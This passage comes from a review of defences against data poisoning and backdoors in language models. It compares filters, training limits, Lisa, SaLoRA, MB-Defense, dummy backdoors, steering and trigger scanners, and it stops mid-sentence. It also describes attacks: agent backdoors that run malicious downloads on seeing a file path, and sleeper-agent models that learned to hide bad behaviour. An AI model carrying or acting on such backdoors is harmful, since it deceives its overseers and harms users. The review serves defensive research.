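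This is a problem for any developer who audits datasets separately. Suppose one supplier provides the poisoned lists and another provides the clean ones. The developer fine-tunes a trial model on each dataset, finds nothing wrong with either, and combines the datasets. Training on the combined data then produces a backdoor that neither trial could have revealed. Reading the examples would not help, because none contains any German. The developer would see the German answers only by training on the combined data and testing the resulting model with questions that include the name.

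The result seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that extra clean data made little difference. In their fine-tuning experiments on Llama, this may be because the data always included refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so the model already had the contrast it needed. That would not explain their pretraining experiments, which had no such refusals built in.

It is too early to say how much this matters in practice. Clarke and colleagues worked with an image classifier and two small language models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and built the poisoned datasets for the study. The regression also does not explain why the smaller language model learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone when there were at least 50,000. One possible defence is to remove templates, tags and other features that identify the data's source before combining datasets, but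 Clarke and colleagues have not tested this.

### Research on better filters and audits

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a programme of defence research. Forethought is mainly concerned about future models with secret loyalties, which covertly serve one person or group. It thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only when AI is much more capable than it was in January 2026, but wants researchers to develop defences in advance.

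The note recommends work on both data filters and audits of the trained model. The audits would include testing the model's behaviour and examining its internal workings. A company that keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data can filter the data before training and use the record to guide the audit. This could help with the problem Clarke and colleagues found, since auditors could see which datasets the company had combined. Without such a record, an attacker might insert examples that never pass through a filter, and the company would have to rely on the audit.

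Forethought would measure a defence by how reliably it stops a wide range of attacks, how much it costs, how many false positives it produces and whether it makes the model less capable. A blue team would set up the best available filters and audits and leave them unchanged while a red team looked for an attack that got past them. The red team would gradually get more power, such as the ability to insert more data or practise against the filters. Once an attack succeeded, the red team would stop changing it and the blue team would try to improve its defences. The aim is defences that also work against attacks the blue team has not seen.

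The note suggests focusing about 55% of additional research on companies that audit their models but do not track their training data, and about 40% on companies that do both. Forethought considers full tracking the better long-term solution, but expects companies to lack it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

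## Limiting what the model learns during training

Filters miss some poisoned examples, so a developer may also want to change the training to weaken the effect of any that get through. The simplest ways are to train for less time or let fewer weights change. Other methods keep the model close to behaviour the provider already trusts, but their designers mostly wanted to keep the model refusing harmful requests, and there is little reason to expect these methods to stop a hidden backdoor. A method from January 2026 does target hidden backdoors, and it removed almost all of them in its own tests, where the attacker had poisoned a fifth of the data.

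### Stopping early

Each training step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A developer who takes fewer steps, or smaller ones, limits how far the weights can move in total.

Wan and colleagues tried stopping training early and lowering the learning rate against their sentiment attack with 100 dirty-label examples. The poisoned examples were outliers and took longer to learn, so the model's accuracy on ordinary texts rose much faster than the attack's success rate. After two epochs, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 21.4% of the triggered texts, compared with 92.8% after ten, and its ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower. Training for all ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate was worse on both measures, with 29.9% of triggered texts misclassified and ordinary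 accuracy 8% lower. The delay in learning poisoned examples also explains why the team's loss filter worked after two epochs but not after six.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because a developer can track accuracy but can't see whether the model is learning an unknown backdoor. Wan and colleagues note that the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up without knowing whether there is an attack. Larger models also learned the poison in fewer epochs.

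An attack with enough poisoned examples can succeed even in a short run. Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it for three epochs. Their attacks succeeded 83.5–96.3% of the time. Developers who already train for two or three epochs cannot shorten training much further.

### Changing fewer weights

LoRA restricts the size of the update instead of the length of training. The update it adds to a fixed weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two smaller ones:

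$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ limits how complex the update can be. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4% as many.

In March 2026, Help Net Security reported that researchers had tried LoRA as a defence against ProAttack, their own clean-label attack that uses the wording of an instruction as its trigger. They reasoned that a small update is less able to link a trigger to the attacker's answer. LoRA substantially lowered the attack's success rate on several text-classification datasets and largely preserved accuracy. Other methods that train few parameters had a similar effect.

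The attack's success rate rose again at higher LoRA ranks. Zhao Shuai, the study's first author, said the right rank depends on the task and that the need to tune it carefully limits LoRA as a general-purpose defence. The team designed the defence for clean-label attacks, and its effect on dirty-label attacks needs more study.

The re-runs by Li and colleagues give the idea mixed support. LoRA failed to plant the BadAgent backdoor in small models, but BackdoorUnalign succeeded with a form of LoRA with a rank of 64. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model is safe just because it was trained with LoRA.

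A lower rank also does not reliably protect a model's refusals. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune four chat models on Alpaca without adding any harmful examples. Fine-tuning at rank 16 raised the share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered unsafely from 0 to 23.7%. Doubling the rank raised that share to 31.7% but lowered it for the other three models.

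### Alternating between the customer's data and safety data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, propose a method for providers who fine-tune models on customers' uploads. The provider keeps its own collection of safe examples and switches back and forth between these and the customer's data. Let $f(w)$ be the loss on the safety data and $h(w)$ the loss on the customer's data, for a model with weights $w$. Each round has two parts:

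$$\tilde{w}_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\; f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2,$$

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\; h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde{w}_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

The last term in each line penalises drift and grows with the square of the model's distance from where the previous part ended. A larger $\rho$ keeps the model closer to that point. In practice, the provider approximates each minimum by taking a fixed number of steps, by default 100 on the safety data and then 900 on the customer's.

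The penalty matters because short periods of safety training do little without it. In one test, 10% of a customer's 5,000 examples were harmful and the rest taught the model to judge film reviews. After ordinary fine-tuning, a classifier flagged 51.6% of the model's answers to malicious instructions as unsafe. Alternating between safety training and fine-tuning without the penalty lowered this harmful score to 46% when the steps were split evenly, but only to 48.4% when safety training got 100 steps for every 900 of fine-tuning. With the penalty, the score fell to 40.2%, and accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 95%.

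Those scores look high partly because the model was not very safe to begin with. Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data gave a harmful score of about 35% with or without Lisa, so Lisa prevented roughly two thirds of the increase that the harmful examples caused.

Most of the protection seems to come from the penalty. When Huang and colleagues used it without any safety data, the harmful score was even lower, at 32.3%, but accuracy fell to 87.3% because the model could not change enough to learn the task. The full method can also reduce accuracy on harder tasks. On school mathematics problems, it lowered the harmful score of a Llama 2 model from 52.3% to 36.8% and the share of correct answers from 22.1% to 17.9%. The method took only about 8% more time and 3 gigabytes more memory.

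A simple filter did about as well as Lisa. Huang and colleagues tested datasets in which between 10% and 100% of the examples were harmful. When they removed the examples that a moderation model flagged and then fine-tuned as usual, the average harmful score was 39.1%, compared with 39.9% for Lisa alone. Using both lowered it to 34.2%, so a provider facing openly harmful data has good reason to combine them.

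### Keeping updates away from safety features

SaLoRA restricts the direction of the weight update. Li, Si and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests and their safe answers from a chat model's internal activity. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data, the classifier's accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer. They concluded that fine-tuning had altered the internal features that normally lead the model to refuse.

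To preserve these features, they run about 300 harmful requests with safe answers through the original model and record each layer's output. A technique called singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of this output. If these directions form the columns of a matrix $U$, the layer's new output for an input $x$ is

$$Wx + C\,\Delta W\,x, \qquad C = I - UU^{\top},$$

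where $\Delta W$ is the change that LoRA has learned and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by $C$ deletes the part of the change that lies along the protected directions. If the only protected direction were the horizontal axis, for example, a change of $(3, 4)$ would become $(0, 4)$.

This restriction makes training harder, so SaLoRA also sets starting values for the LoRA matrices that suit the customer's task. Without these values, the model learned the task less well than with ordinary LoRA. The preparation took about seven minutes for a three-hour training run.

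In the Alpaca experiment, Llama 2 7B gave unsafe answers to 3.5% of the requests after fine-tuning with SaLoRA at rank 16, compared with 23.7% after ordinary LoRA. Mistral gave unsafe answers to 47.8% of the requests before fine-tuning, 82.5% after ordinary LoRA and 31.7% after SaLoRA. The test was somewhat favourable to SaLoRA because the requests came from the same collection as those used to calculate the protected directions. It also involved no attacker, since the aim was to stop harmless data from accidentally weakening refusals.

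### Preparing the model beforehand

A provider can also prepare a model before any customer's data arrives. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that harmful fine-tuning shifts the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside it. Their method simulates such shifts during safety training, so that the model learns to give safe answers in spite of them:

$$\min_w\; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho}\; f(w, \epsilon).$$

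Here $\epsilon$ is the disturbance added to the embeddings, and $\rho$ now limits its size. Each training step takes two passes, one to find the disturbance that raises the safety loss most and another to update the weights with that disturbance in place. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) points out that this takes a lot of memory because the provider has to store information for every layer. It explores disturbing only some of them.

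The protection can wear off as the customer's training continues. In tests of Lisa with 10% harmful data, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 44.7% to 34.6% when the customer uploaded 1,000 examples. With 5,000 examples, the score was 52.7%, slightly worse than the 51.6% without Vaccine. Adding Lisa during fine-tuning lowered that score to 32.3%.

*Representation Noising* (2024) introduces RepNoise, a defence for the harder case where the attacker has the model's weights and the provider no longer controls the training. Ordinary safety training tends to teach a model to refuse without removing its harmful abilities, so further training can easily recover them. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random directions, which leaves less information to recover. The paper claims a defence only against harmful data of the same kind that the provider used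 when applying RepNoise.

### An independent test

In May 2026, Li and colleagues reported tests of Lisa and SaLoRA on small open models. For Lisa, they mixed 200 harmful examples into 2,000 fine-tuning examples. For SaLoRA, 5% of the 5,000 examples were openly harmful questions and answers.

| Defence | Model | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | Llama, 3 billion, instruction-tuned | Harmful outputs | 89% | 78.5% |
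| Lisa | Qwen, 4 billion, instruction-tuned | Harmful outputs | 90% | 77.5% |
| Lisa | Llama, 1 billion, base | Harmful outputs | 88.5% | 79.5% |
| SaLoRA | Llama, 3 billion, instruction-tuned | Harmful requests not refused | 96% | 84% |
| SaLoRA | Qwen, 4 billion, instruction-tuned | Harmful requests not refused | 94% | 88% |

Both defences helped a little, but neither left a model fit to release. Lisa lowered scores by 9 to 12.5 percentage points, close to the 11.4 points in the original film-review test, but from a much higher starting level. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in scale, training and scoring explain the higher scores. SaLoRA's gain on Qwen could be due to chance, because the test used only 100 requests.

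The Lisa test is also hard to interpret because the models barely learned the customer's task, which was to label film reviews as positive or negative. They got only 53–55% right, with or without Lisa. Guessing would give about 50%, and Huang and colleagues had reached 95% on the same task. The test therefore gives little support to Li and colleagues' conclusion that Lisa does not sacrifice the customer's task.

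They also repeated SaLoRA's original kind of test, with harmless data only. Ordinary LoRA raised the Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95% and SaLoRA raised it to 99%, while Qwen's stayed at 99% or more throughout. There was little damage for SaLoRA to prevent, so this test is weak evidence for or against it.

### Why protecting refusals may not stop a backdoor

Lisa, Vaccine and RepNoise were designed to defend against harmful fine-tuning, and SaLoRA to prevent the accidental loss of refusals. Each relies on examples of harmful requests to define the behaviour it protects. If a backdoor makes a model recommend a product, the model can still refuse every harmful request, and the loss on Lisa's safety data will not change.

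Even when the backdoor concerns harmful requests, the provider's safety examples do not contain the trigger, so a model can learn to refuse ordinary harmful requests while still complying with triggered ones. The safety data might also make the backdoor more precise, since Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples without a trigger can help a model tie the attacker's behaviour to the trigger alone. SaLoRA also leaves plenty of room for a backdoor, since in its original tests it protected only 32 of several thousand directions per layer.

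Lisa's penalty on drift might still make a model learn a backdoor more slowly, because it resists every large change to the weights. This is a guess, since neither the original experiments on Lisa and SaLoRA nor the re-tests above included a trigger.

Li and colleagues did test a third defence, Obliviate, against hidden triggers. It aims to remove backdoors already in the pretrained model by boosting certain neurons and constraining the model's attention during fine-tuning. They tested it on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, with two published backdoors and two classification tasks. Without the defence, the triggers worked at least 99.7% of the time. Obliviate cut this to between 4% and 43.3% when the developer trained small extra layers called adapters. With LoRA, it cut the rate to 10.3% in the best case and did not reduce it in the worst. It is unclear how well these results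 would carry over to a chatbot with poisoned fine-tuning data.

### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Kim and Lee's MB-Defense targets backdoors in instruction-tuned models. The developer doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or intended behaviour to use it.

In the first stage, the developer adds four triggers of their own to the training data and pairs each with a meaningless string of words. Each trigger appears in 1% of the examples. The model trains on these together with any poison already in the data, and Kim and Lee expect the model to develop a shared internal pattern for all the triggers.

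The second stage breaks that pattern. The developer takes 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check, and makes copies containing the defensive triggers. Let $x$ be an instruction, $y$ its proper answer, $x_d$ the instruction with a defensive trigger and $y_d$ the meaningless string. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)\right].$$

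$\text{CE}(x,y)$ is the ordinary loss on the clean answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The second term rewards the model for giving the proper answer a higher probability than the meaningless one when the input contains a defensive trigger, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. If the triggers do share a pattern, training the model to ignore the developer's triggers should also make it ignore the attacker's.

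The table shows attack success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that an attacker trained to be rude whenever a trigger appeared. Fine-mixing replaces half of the model's weights with those of a clean model and then fine-tunes the mixed model on clean data.

| Trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | ONION | Fine-mixing | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 29.4% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
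| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 80.3% | 0% |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 80.6% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| Style of another model | 83.5% | 1.8% | 53.7% | 0.5% | 0% |

Kim and Lee also tested MB-Defense against an attack that made models refuse ordinary requests, and on three other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Across all 32 combinations, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time after MB-Defense. In a further test, where the trigger was a natural phrase that a user might well type, MB-Defense reduced the success rate from 83.5% to 0% for rudeness and from 89.4% to 1.4% for refusals.

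The defence reduces accuracy somewhat. After the rudeness attacks, defended versions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen answered 76.6–81.2% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90.4% for a version trained on clean data. The poisoning itself caused more than half of that loss.

Kim and Lee found some evidence for the shared pattern when they compared how the attacker's and defensive triggers changed the model's internal state. The changes overlapped by about 25% for rudeness and 37% for refusals, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions. For the rare word and the inserted sentence, however, an unrelated harmless insertion overlapped with the attacker's trigger about as much as the defensive triggers did. The model may therefore be learning, in part, to ignore anything odd in its input. That would still be useful, but it might not help when the trigger is an ordinary topic.

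The defence also depends on using the right number of defensive triggers. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to be rude, four triggers kept every attack's success rate at or below 0.5%, but with six, the attacks succeeded between 38.5% and 97.2% of the time. The rare-word attack succeeded 7.3% of the time with no defence and 78.9% with six triggers. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model that anything unusual calls for an unusual answer. A developer could check for this by planting one more trigger, leaving it out of the second stage and testing whether it still works.

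The largest doubt about MB-Defense is whether it works at lower poison rates. Kim and Lee's attacker controlled about 10,400 of the 52,000 examples, five times as many as the developer's 2,080 defensive ones. If the attacker had only 100 examples, the defensive ones would outnumber them by about twenty to one, and the two kinds of trigger might not merge in the same way. Repeating the experiment with a few hundred poisoned examples and a topic as the trigger would be a much better test of whether MB-Defense works against the attacks developers are likely to face.

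## Detecting and repairing a poisoned model after training

A developer who suspects that a finished model contains a backdoor can train it further, alter particular weights, search for the trigger, or leave the model alone and screen its inputs. Further training on clean data, the obvious remedy, works well in some experiments and hardly at all in others. A method from June 2026 did much better by planting a second backdoor and then removing both together, but it requires the developer to guess correctly what the attacker wanted the model to do.

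### Two simple repairs

Qiang and colleagues, who described blue teaming as "notably inadequate" in a 2024 paper, also tested two repairs. They fine-tuned four models on data that included 60 poisoned examples, roughly 1.5% of the set. When a film review ended with the trigger, the models almost always classified it as positive.

The first repair puts two clean worked examples in the prompt, before the review the model has to classify. The second trains the poisoned model further on clean examples. For comparison, the team tried ONION, which deletes words that make a text less fluent. The table shows accuracy on negative reviews, and the last four columns are for poisoned models and reviews that contain the trigger.

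| Model | Never poisoned | No repair | Examples in prompt | Clean training | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b | 96.5% | 10.9% | 42.1% | 98.0% | 49.4% |
| LLaMA2-13b | 96.1% | 0.9% | 92.1% | 95.7% | 93.0% |
| Flan-T5-3b | 94.5% | 6.1% | 7.1% | 97.6% | 50.0% |
| Flan-T5-11b | 96.1% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 98.0% | 51.0% |

The examples in the prompt nearly stopped the backdoor from working in one model but had almost no effect on the two Flan-T5 models. They also leave the weights unchanged, so the backdoor would still work whenever a prompt lacked the examples.

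Clean training restored accuracy on negative reviews in all four models. It overcorrected in LLaMA2-7b, whose accuracy on positive reviews fell to 86.1%, compared with 99.2% for the model that was never poisoned.

The ranking changed on a second task, Massive, in which the models sort requests by topic. ONION brought LLaMA2-7b back to 92.2%, while clean training reached 70.6%. ONION also led on the other three models, by 14 to 17 percentage points. Qiang and colleagues conclude that clean training makes poisoned models about as good as unpoisoned ones, and that ONION is ineffective on most models. Both conclusions fit the film review results, but on Massive, clean training left every model at least 16 points short of its unpoisoned version.

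### Whether clean training is a cure

The conditions favoured clean training, because the clean examples came from the same datasets that the attacker had poisoned. A company that downloads a model may not know which task the attacker targeted.

Results from other experiments vary widely. Li and colleagues took models that an attack had taught to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and retrained them on refusals. Retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 56% to 6% on one model, but on another the rate rose from 82% to 88%. The six-point rise could easily be chance, but retraining clearly didn't help the second model.

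Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found similar variation within a single model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Retraining on refusals cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 24% when the trigger was a sentence structure, but only from 93% to 88% when it was a writing style. The outcome therefore depends on the trigger as well as the model, and the developer doesn't know the trigger.

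*Sleeper Agents*, a study led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, made this problem widely known in January 2024. According to Live Science's *Poisoned AI went rogue during training and couldn't be taught to behave*, the team planted backdoors in models, and supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the bad behaviour. For the adversarial training, they collected prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger and trained the model not to respond that way. The model learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made its bad behaviour harder to notice.

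Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the evidence on fine-tuning as a defence mixed, and describes an attack that aligns the weight changes from poisoned examples with those from clean ones, so that further clean training is less likely to remove the backdoor. Even without such planning, the length-triggered backdoor covered by Help Net Security still worked about 40% of the time after retraining on another task.

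### Backdoors that survive the whole training process

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested how well a backdoor survives a full sequence of clean training. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. This took three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

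The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a malicious program whenever it saw a certain kind of ordinary file path. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The smaller models had success rates of 51.9% and 13.1% after the final stage. The largest model's final rate was 10.5% with a different trigger, an odd string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it.

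These figures are higher than a simpler measure would give, because Hu and colleagues ran every prompt 32 times and counted a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. A score of 92.7% is compatible with a success rate of about 8% per attempt. They argue that the measure is appropriate because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once, which is reasonable for an attack that takes over a computer.

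Fine-tuning even helped the backdoor appear. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models had not learned the conversation format the tests used. Supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, and the success rate rose. A developer who checked the pretrained model for the backdoor could easily have missed it.

Poisoned documents that stated the attacker's rule as a fact produced the 92.7% result, while poisoned sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a habit of responding but do not correct a false belief. If so, clean training may work better against poisoned fine-tuning data, which usually consists of demonstrations. The comparison is loose, though, because fine-tuning poison is introduced later and less clean training follows it.

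Reinforcement learning can fail to remove a backdoor, and it can also strengthen one. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Yiming Zhang (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult an attacker-controlled outside tool. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning with clean data and an unmodified reward, it succeeded 40–98% of the time on inputs like those used in training and 13–30% on held-out tests.

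The attacker's tool returned correct answers, so the model earned more reward by using it than by working alone, and training reinforced its use. The attack requires the model to have access to the tool during reinforcement learning, which a developer can prevent by restricting the services the model can reach. But a test straight after fine-tuning would have shown almost no backdoor. Language models that looked for signs of the attack were little help, because only 4.5% of their alarms were correct.

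### Repairs aimed at the harmful change

Ordinary retraining changes whatever weights lower the loss on clean examples, and the weights behind the backdoor may not be among them. BEEAR, Safe LoRA and Antidote are more targeted.

BEEAR looks for a shift in the model's internal activity that makes it behave harmfully, then trains the model to behave well in spite of the shift. The developer doesn't need to find the trigger, because BEEAR searches the model's internal activity instead of searching through possible words. With $\theta$ for the weights and $\delta$ for the shift, the two steps are roughly

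$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta\; L_{\text{harm}}(\theta, \delta), \qquad \min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta, \delta^*) + L_{\text{useful}}(\theta).$$

BEEAR alternates between two steps. The first finds the shift that makes harmful answers most likely. The second adjusts the weights so that the model gives safe answers with the shift in place, while a further term preserves its ordinary abilities. Vaccine has a similar structure, but BEEAR repairs a model that may already be poisoned. BEEAR can work only if the shift it finds resembles the one the real trigger causes.

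Safe LoRA subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of the same model with it, to find how safety training changed each layer. It then compares these changes with the update that fine-tuning added to each layer. If an update points too far away from the safety changes, Safe LoRA replaces it with its projection onto them, the part of the update that lies in the same directions.

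Safe LoRA does almost the opposite of SaLoRA, described in the previous section. With the horizontal axis as the safety direction, SaLoRA reduced a change of $(3, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$, whereas Safe LoRA would reduce it to $(3, 0)$, keeping only the part in line with the safety training. Safe LoRA does this only to layers that look suspicious, because doing it everywhere could discard much of what the customer's data taught the model.

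Antidote uses a set of harmful examples to score how much each weight contributes to harmful answers, then prunes the highest-scoring weights by setting them to zero. The developer can do this in a single step without knowing how the customer trained the model, but some of the pruned weights may also matter for useful answers.

Safe LoRA and Antidote defend against harmful fine-tuning, but both have failed in some later tests. Like the methods that protect refusals during training, they may miss a backdoor unrelated to harmful requests.

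### Planting a dummy backdoor

The dummy backdoor method is similar in principle to MB-Defense, in which the developer plants their own triggers during training. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) had already reported that when a defender adds known backdoors to a poisoned model, the old and new backdoors cluster together in the model's internal representations. Iwahana and colleagues measured how similar two backdoors are and tested the idea at a much lower poison rate than Kim and Lee.

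Let $h(x)$ be the model's internal activity at some layer for a prompt $x$, and $h(x_t)$ its activity when the prompt also contains trigger $t$. The average change that the trigger causes over a set of prompts $D$ is

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[h(x_t) - h(x)\right].$$

Iwahana and colleagues compared these changes for pairs of triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. All the triggers made the model comply with harmful requests. From the middle layers onwards, the similarity was 0.8 to 1 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and usually 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. The team acknowledges that some of this similarity may arise because the models were about to give similar answers.

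The repair has two stages:

1. The defender trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a trigger of the defender's choice, paired with compliant answers. This creates the dummy backdoor. Separate examples of refusals without the trigger keep the model from losing its ordinary caution.
2. The defender trains the model on 200 requests with the same trigger, now paired with refusals. This removes the dummy backdoor and, if the two share a mechanism, the attacker's backdoor too.

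A company that does its own fine-tuning can add the dummy examples to its training data, while one that downloads a finished model can carry out both stages afterwards. The table shows results for the second case on Llama 3.1, after an attacker added 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones. The first three columns of figures give triggered success rates on 99 harmful requests. The last gives the range of GPT-4o's helpfulness scores, out of 10, on ordinary questions.

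| Defence | Inserted string | Writing style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Retraining on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

Retraining on refusals is the most useful comparison, because it also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but uses no dummy trigger. The large difference suggests that planting and removing the dummy backdoor has an effect beyond that of training on refusals alone. The pruning result is weak evidence about Antidote, since this version removed the smallest half of the LoRA weights regardless of whether they contributed to harm.

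BEEAR suppressed the attack fairly well when the trigger was an inserted string, but it reduced the helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6, which would make the model nearly useless. When the trigger was a writing style, the attack still worked more than half the time. These results come from a rival team's set-up, and BEEAR might have done better with different settings.

The dummy backdoor also worked on Qwen and Mistral models. Across the three model families and three types of trigger, no attack succeeded more than 7.1% of the time after the repair. The method removed three attacker backdoors from one model at once, and it worked on a smaller Qwen model when the team trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Repairing the finished Mistral model lowered its helpfulness score from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

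The main weakness is that the defender has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker planted. Iwahana and colleagues also tested backdoors that made Mistral begin its answers with an insult. A dummy backdoor with the same purpose cut the backdoors' success rates from at least 96% to at most 3%, but an insult dummy did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. Planting a dummy for every behaviour an attacker might want would require more training and could damage the model.

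This seems to conflict with the MB-Defense results, where the developer's triggers led to meaningless strings but still helped remove backdoors for rudeness and refusals. The two teams used different training methods and very different poison rates. Running both defences on the same poisoned models would show whether a developer has to know the attacker's aim.

Iwahana and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the defence. Such an attacker might design a backdoor whose internal changes differ from those of any dummy the defender is likely to use. The attacker would not know which trigger the defender will choose, but the similarity between triggers of different types suggests that the trigger matters less than the behaviour it sets off.

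### Steering the model away from its backdoor

If a backdoor corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, a user might be able to switch it off without any training. Activation steering adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activity at some layer while the model is running:

$$h'(x) = h(x) + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. The difficulty is finding the right $v$ without knowing the trigger.

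In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were thinking of people who download "abliterated" models, which someone has altered to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have that word in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and a backdoor could easily come with the alteration.

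They took their first set of directions from Anthropic's published method for detecting sleeper agents. The method uses a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, and the team built theirs from the six questions in Anthropic's post. Steering along these directions worked no better than steering along random ones. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for the method.

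Anthropic's probes could still work for detection despite the negative result. A direction can reveal that a backdoor is active without causing the behaviour, so changing the model's activations along that direction may not stop it. Comparing against random directions was important because any large change to the activations can disrupt a backdoor by disrupting the model in general.

Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the harm that steering does to a model's written answers. Another LessWrong post, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, re-examined two published repairs, one that disables parts of the model and one that steers it. It sorted answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, instead of only checking whether the attacker's behaviour had gone. Measured this way, the success rate of steering fell from 75% to 28% on a Qwen model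 and from 95% to 46% on Llama 2, and the success rate of disabling parts of Llama 2 fell from 30% to 1%. In many of the apparent successes, the model had stopped obeying the attacker but had not gone back to giving good answers.

### Searching the model for a trigger

A developer who found the trigger could test for the backdoor directly and train against it. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that searches for triggers in models whose weights are available. The scanner needs no further training or prior knowledge of the backdoor, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

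The scanner first gets the model to reproduce text that it memorised in training, since poisoned models tend to leak their poisoned examples. It then picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers by three signs: a real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, makes the output much less random, and often still works when changed slightly.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it is better at finding a backdoor that makes an agent run a fixed command than one that makes a chatbot subtly favour a politician. The third sign may also be weak for precise backdoors. For example, the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in a Llama model rarely responded to phrases similar to the trigger. If the trigger is the length of the input, the scanner has no fragment of text to find.

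Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that depend on meaning, such as the model's belief that it is a certain year. They assumed that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find out when it happens. Their method learns a steering vector that makes the model misbehave without the trigger, then compares the vector with interpretable internal features. It identified the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

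### Checking inputs while the model is in use

A company can look for triggers in what users send even if it cannot inspect or retrain the model, for example because the supplier offers access only over the internet. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, which does this for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

BEAT adds the user's message to a probe, a harmful request that the model normally refuses, and checks whether the model still refuses. If the message contains the trigger, the model becomes much more likely to answer the probe. Other messages make little difference, even if they are harmful.

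The model's answers vary, so BEAT samples ten answers to the probe alone and ten to the probe with the user's message. It keeps only the first ten words of each, where refusals usually appear, and converts them into vectors that represent their meaning. If $M(p)$ stands for the answers to probe $p$ and $M(p+x)$ for the answers when the user's message $x$ follows it, BEAT raises an alarm when

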